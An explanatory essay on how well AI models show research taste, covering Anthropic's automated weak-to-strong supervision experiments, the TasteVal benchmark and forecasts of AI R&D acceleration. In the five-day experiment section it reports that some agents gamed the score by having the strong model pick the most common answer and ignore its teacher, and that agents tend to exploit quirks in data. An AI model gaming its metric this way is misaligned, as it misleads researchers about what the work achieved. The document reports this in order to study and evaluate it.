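AI has also improved on problems where the goal is clear but nobody knows what a solution will look like. On the most open-ended problems that Anthropic's staff give it, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judges these sessions, so the exact figure may be unreliable.

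In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the cause in about two hours, while a person would have needed two or three days. The work took skill, but nobody had to decide what was worth doing, because everyone wanted the crashes to stop.

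### Running experiments for five days

A researcher must also decide which experiments are worth running. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents made these decisions while working on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model supervises the training of a stronger one, and the researcher tries to get the strong model to outperform its supervisor. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

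The score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

*share recovered* = (*taught* − *weak*) / (*best* − *weak*)

Here *weak* is the weak model's performance, *taught* is the strong model's performance after the weak model has taught it, and *best* is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong model could get 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap.

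Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five more days, for a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97%. The copies proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings, at a cost of about $18,000.

The best method also carried over to tasks the agents hadn't worked on, recovering 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made programming worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its normal training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic thinks the limits of an early trial may partly explain this, but also says that its agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with.

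Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it had the strong model pick that answer and ignore its teacher. Anthropic disqualified such entries.

People chose the problem and the scoring rule, and Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation". People also gave each agent a different, vague starting point. Without these starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and recovered much less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the human researchers did.

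Anthropic suggests that agents could make up for poor research taste by trying far more ideas. That can work when the agents get a score soon after trying each idea. The team lead couldn't do this, because the company can carry out only one plan a quarter. Better weak-to-strong methods could still help with such problems indirectly, if they let people train AI graders for work that is hard to check.

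### TasteVal's eight tasks

Because those agents wrote their own code, their success could have come from either good choices or fast programming. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. The model under test describes experiments in words, and a second AI agent, always Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The model then decides what to try next.

The benchmark's eight AI research tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published one they didn't use. In it, a researcher must choose 500 million tokens of text from a pool of about 5 billion, in nine languages, to train a small language model. The score is the model's average prediction error, with every language counting equally.

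The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one AI chip. The experts used the same coding agent but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the standard for the models.

The main measure is a compute multiplier:

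*compute multiplier* = *expert's computing hours* / *model's computing hours*

Both figures are the time needed to reach the same score. If an expert needs all 40 hours to reach their final score and a model matches it in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, which means it needed less than half the experts' computing time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37 because results varied widely between tasks. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

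Models were still worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

### Why the two trends differ

Since December 2025, the leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months, compared with every 14.0 months before. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how good each model's final result was, regardless of computing time. By that measure, performance has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

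The two measures can differ because progress on a task usually slows down. Suppose an expert's score rises like this, where 1 is the expert's final score:

| Hours of computing | Expert's score | Compute multiplier of a model that ends with this score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

To double its multiplier, a weak model has to raise its final score from 0.50 to 0.70, while a model close to the expert's level only has to go from 0.95 to 1.00. So if final scores improve at a steady pace, the multiplier will grow faster as models approach the expert. This may explain part of the acceleration, although the real calculation is more complicated because it also compares models with each other.

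Which measure matters depends on what someone wants to know. A laboratory short of chips benefits greatly from reaching the same result in half the time. The slower trend is more relevant to whether AI will find much better solutions than people do.

### Hiding the score

One objection to TasteVal is that it tests how well a model can improve a number that someone else has chosen. Jaffe and Sherburn largely acknowledge this. They made the tasks easy to score, usually in under ten minutes, and say that researchers at the leading AI companies rarely have such a clear measure of progress. They also say that recent gains came mostly from better tuning and adapting known methods.

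To look for original ideas, the researchers had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted. The classifier found no components that were new to the literature in these solutions or in the experts' solutions, so this doesn't show that the models were less inventive than the experts. The tasks may not have required new ideas.

On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring rule, the scores and the data normally used to check progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models usually built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

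The sceptics would expect the multipliers to fall, and Todd would point out that both models' multipliers fell by about the same proportion. If that is typical, hiding the score makes models worse without slowing their improvement. But the evidence is weak, because it covers only two models and four tasks, and neither fall was statistically significant. In addition, the experts could see the score, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done without it.

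Even in this version, the models had a correct score to guess, whereas a team lead deciding what the company should care about has none.

### Avoiding a researcher's wrong turn

Anthropic also studied smaller decisions in real research. In sessions from January to March 2026, it found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took a detour before getting back on track. Claude models saw only the work before the detour and suggested what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the idea from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the idea from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

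As Anthropic acknowledges, the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the company's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose well 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model will then choose well in 80% of the cases where the researcher made a mistake, even though the two are equally skilled. In practice, the same situations are probably hard for both, so an equally skilled model would choose well in fewer of those cases.

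All the models were tested on the same moments, so this selection doesn't explain why the newer one did better. The AI judge might explain it, if it favors the way newer Claude models write. The judge also had the actual outcome of the researcher's choice but had to predict the outcome of the model's suggestion, because nobody had tried it. With 129 moments, each percentage is uncertain by about eight points either way.

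Still, this is closer to everyday research judgment than a task with an automatic score is. The researcher had already chosen the question, such as why a training run kept crashing, but nobody had decided how to measure progress towards the answer.

### Choosing the goal

There is much less evidence about whether models can choose goals well, and most of it is unfavorable. METR's task of designing new evaluations comes close to testing this, since a model has to decide what is worth measuring. On SnyderBench, even the newest models mostly lost on the value of their questions, and on TASTE the best model was much worse than researchers at picking the better proposal. The judges trained on citations do better, but they choose between ideas people have already had. Anthropic says "large performance gaps persist" when Claude has to choose goals in engineering or research.

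Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on whether research taste improves as fast as other skills. Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of how fast taste is improving into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will become superhuman. The model's probability that better research taste alone would make AI progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. These results assume that AI gets better at choosing problems as fast as it gets better at designing experiments, which TasteVal didn't test. Jaffe and Sherburn call the results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts.

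AI research could speed up even if people still chose all the goals. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so researchers who only had to set directions could each oversee far more work. Research already shows signs of speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

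That doesn't show whether AI has started to choose research directions well or only carries out people's choices faster. Outsiders can't easily find out, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

### Where each side has been right

Models have become better at rating philosophical arguments, solving open-ended engineering problems and picking the next step in an investigation, so sceptics who expected AI to stall on tasks without an automatic score have been wrong so far. Some of this improvement seems to come without special training, as Todd's side argues. Jaffe and Sherburn think the AI companies may not yet be training models specifically to design better experiments. If so, the improvement on TasteVal is a by-product of models' general progress.

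The sceptics have been right that AI does worse when people leave more of the decision to it. Models do best when they have both a goal and a score, worse when they have a goal but can't see the score, and worst when they have to decide what is worth measuring or asking.

But how easy a task is to check is only a rough guide to how fast AI will improve at it. In another part of TasteVal, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions of them. These predictions are very easy to check, but since GPT-4 Turbo, models have closed only about half the gap between repeating the last score and the best possible prediction. On the current trend, they won't close 90% of it until October 2030.

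The claim that machines can't decide what outcomes are worth remains largely untested, because people had already decided this before nearly all of these experiments began. In the nine-language task, for example, a model might find an excellent way to reduce errors in Zulu, but Jaffe and Sherburn had already decided that Zulu, with 12 million tokens in the pool, should count as much as Mandarin Chinese, with 1.47 billion.
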